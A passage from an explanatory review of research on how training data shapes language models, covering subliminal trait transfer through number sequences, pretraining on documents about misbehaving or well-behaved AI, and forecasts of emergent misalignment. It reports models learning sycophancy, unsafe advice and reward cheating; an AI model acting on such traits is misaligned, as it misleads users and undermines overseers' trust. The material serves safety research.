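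The argument assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher that has only received an instruction has the same weights as before. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why the trait still passes to the student. The instruction works largely by adding one pattern to the teacher's activations. When researchers removed this pattern while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student.

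Later experiments disagree about how much the models have to share:

- *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that even a skill can pass between copies of the same Qwen model. A student that copied its teacher's answers to unrelated instructions got 59.8 percent of letter-counting questions right, a gain of 32.5 points. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family gained nothing.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.
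- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* worked with base models and found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture.

On this evidence, the effect does not require shared starting weights, but they seem to make it much stronger, at least when the data are only numbers. Transfer through ordinary language may depend less on them, since Draganov and colleagues found that it occurs between different model families.

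The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They found that the trait transferred best with a medium-sized adapter and did not transfer when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect can occur without such adapters. The conflict is unresolved, though it may arise because the two studies used different kinds of model.

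Nief and colleagues also show that changing a few words in the system prompt can greatly change a model's choices. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, it named wolves 97.9 percent of the time. With Qwen's standard prompt, which identifies it as Qwen from Alibaba, the rate fell to 0.9 percent. Even someone who knew all the training data and the teacher's preference would have needed to know the system prompt to predict the student's choice.

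Someone who knows which model wrote the numbers, what that model had been told and how closely the student is related to it can predict the student's favourite animal fairly well. Reading the numbers alone gives no way to predict it, much as a search of the screened examples failed to predict the preference for Reagan. For data written by other models, a record of their source may be more useful than their content.

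### Writing about AI as training data

All of these experiments changed the data late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed it from the beginning. They tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make a model more likely to behave dangerously itself, a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary web text for the first, and the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out for the second. For the other two, they used ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

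The researchers then asked the models questions that each described such a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. They had written documents for 2,671 of these questions and held out another 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action.

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
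|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a very large effect, which carried over to the other questions. The documents about bad behaviour had little effect, and it didn't carry over. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one 50 percent of the time, so the rise in misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent mostly shows the loss of a weak preference for aligned answers and doesn't show a preference for misaligned ones.

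All four models then went through the same post-training. Under a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pre-training picked the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. So the added documents still affected the models' choices after post-training. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was now less misaligned than the one with ordinary pre-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to remove in post-training if the model has learned to represent it clearly.

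The forecast was partly successful. The hypothesis predates the experiment and correctly predicted the direction of all three changes to the base model on the questions with matching documents. But a forecaster relying on it would have been wrong about the lasting effect of the bad examples and would have had no reason to expect the good examples to have a much larger effect.

One percent comes to about 5.5 billion tokens, more than the roughly 4 billion used in the first stage of post-training, on example conversations. Each question that had documents had more than 2,700 of them on average. Still, the researchers got most of the benefit with a tenth as much text, or less, when they added it near the end of pre-training. After post-training, a model trained on the good examples only at the very end of pre-training picked the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2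 percent for one trained on them throughout.

The models are small, and choosing between two written actions is very different from acting. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics or programming, which developers now use heavily. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment, so a model that starts with a better character can still lose it after training on a small set of bad answers.

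### Base model or feedback

If pre-training has such a lasting effect, a forecaster might learn more from knowing which base model a developer started with than what feedback the model later received. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using short scenes. In one, someone who has baked a cake asks how it tasted. The model is given the true opinion of the person answering, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing".

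The researchers explained these picks with a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech in people. It gives every possible remark $u$ a total value

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms stand for telling the listener the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance those two aims in a certain way. The weights $\omega$ describe the trade-off. Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights throughout training for eight combinations of two starting models (from the Qwen and Llama families), two sets of feedback and two training methods.

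Qwen gave more weight to the truth than Llama whichever feedback and method Murthy and colleagues used. As they had predicted, a dataset designed to reward truthfulness raised the weight on information more than one that emphasises harmlessness. The feedback shifted both models without making them alike, and the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pre-training data may matter more than the feedback or the method.

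Their caution is justified. Both starting models had already been through their developers' own post-training, so the difference between them need not come from pre-training. Each run also went through the feedback only once. In a contrary result, one of the two methods brought all the models to a similar balance between seeming informative and seeming kind. Still, the study supports a practical rule that two developers who use the same feedback on different starting models shouldn't expect the same trade-offs.

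### Forecasts made beforehand

Researchers found emergent misalignment and subliminal learning first and explained them afterwards. Since then, several teams have made predictions that could have failed.

The other paper named *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompt works better as inoculation the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. A developer can easily test this before training and choose a prompt accordingly.

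*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) predicted that a habit learned under a special instruction would spread further if the character the instruction evokes were closer to the model's default character. To test this, the researchers trained a model to write in its default style under instructions such as one called "Competitor", then taught it new behaviour under the same instruction. In all nine cases, the behaviour became less confined to its original setting. For cheating to earn rewards under "Competitor", the measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

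Signs inside a network can also give early warning of misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature rose when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, while the usual tests still found no misalignment. Misalignment appeared with a larger share of bad answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before the harmful training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The paper describes some of these signals as only potential, but they would help predict which questions will bring out the malice, which the character explanation leaves open.

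The most exact forecasts come from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice in one field and measured how often the habit appeared in others. The two rates follow a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31 percent of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84 percent of the time, the forecast for home repairs would be 50 percent.

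For each pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted all five models. Training for longer or at a different speed mostly moved a model along its line. Training only the last few layers gave a flatter line for unsafe advice, so less of it spread. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. $R^2$ is a skill score like the one used for other forecasts, with the average rate as the baseline.

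The higher figure, for sycophancy, is less impressive because sycophancy spread almost completely, so guessing the same rate in every field would have worked nearly as well. Unsafe advice spread only partly, which makes it harder to predict, and some models were exceptions. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

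This is still a forecast of how a model will behave in a field where nobody has tested it, but it requires more than the training data. The forecaster also needs results from other models, has to measure the new model in the field it was trained on, and has to know which trait to look for. A line fitted to unsafe advice can't be used to predict whether a model trained on old bird names will get the number of American states wrong.
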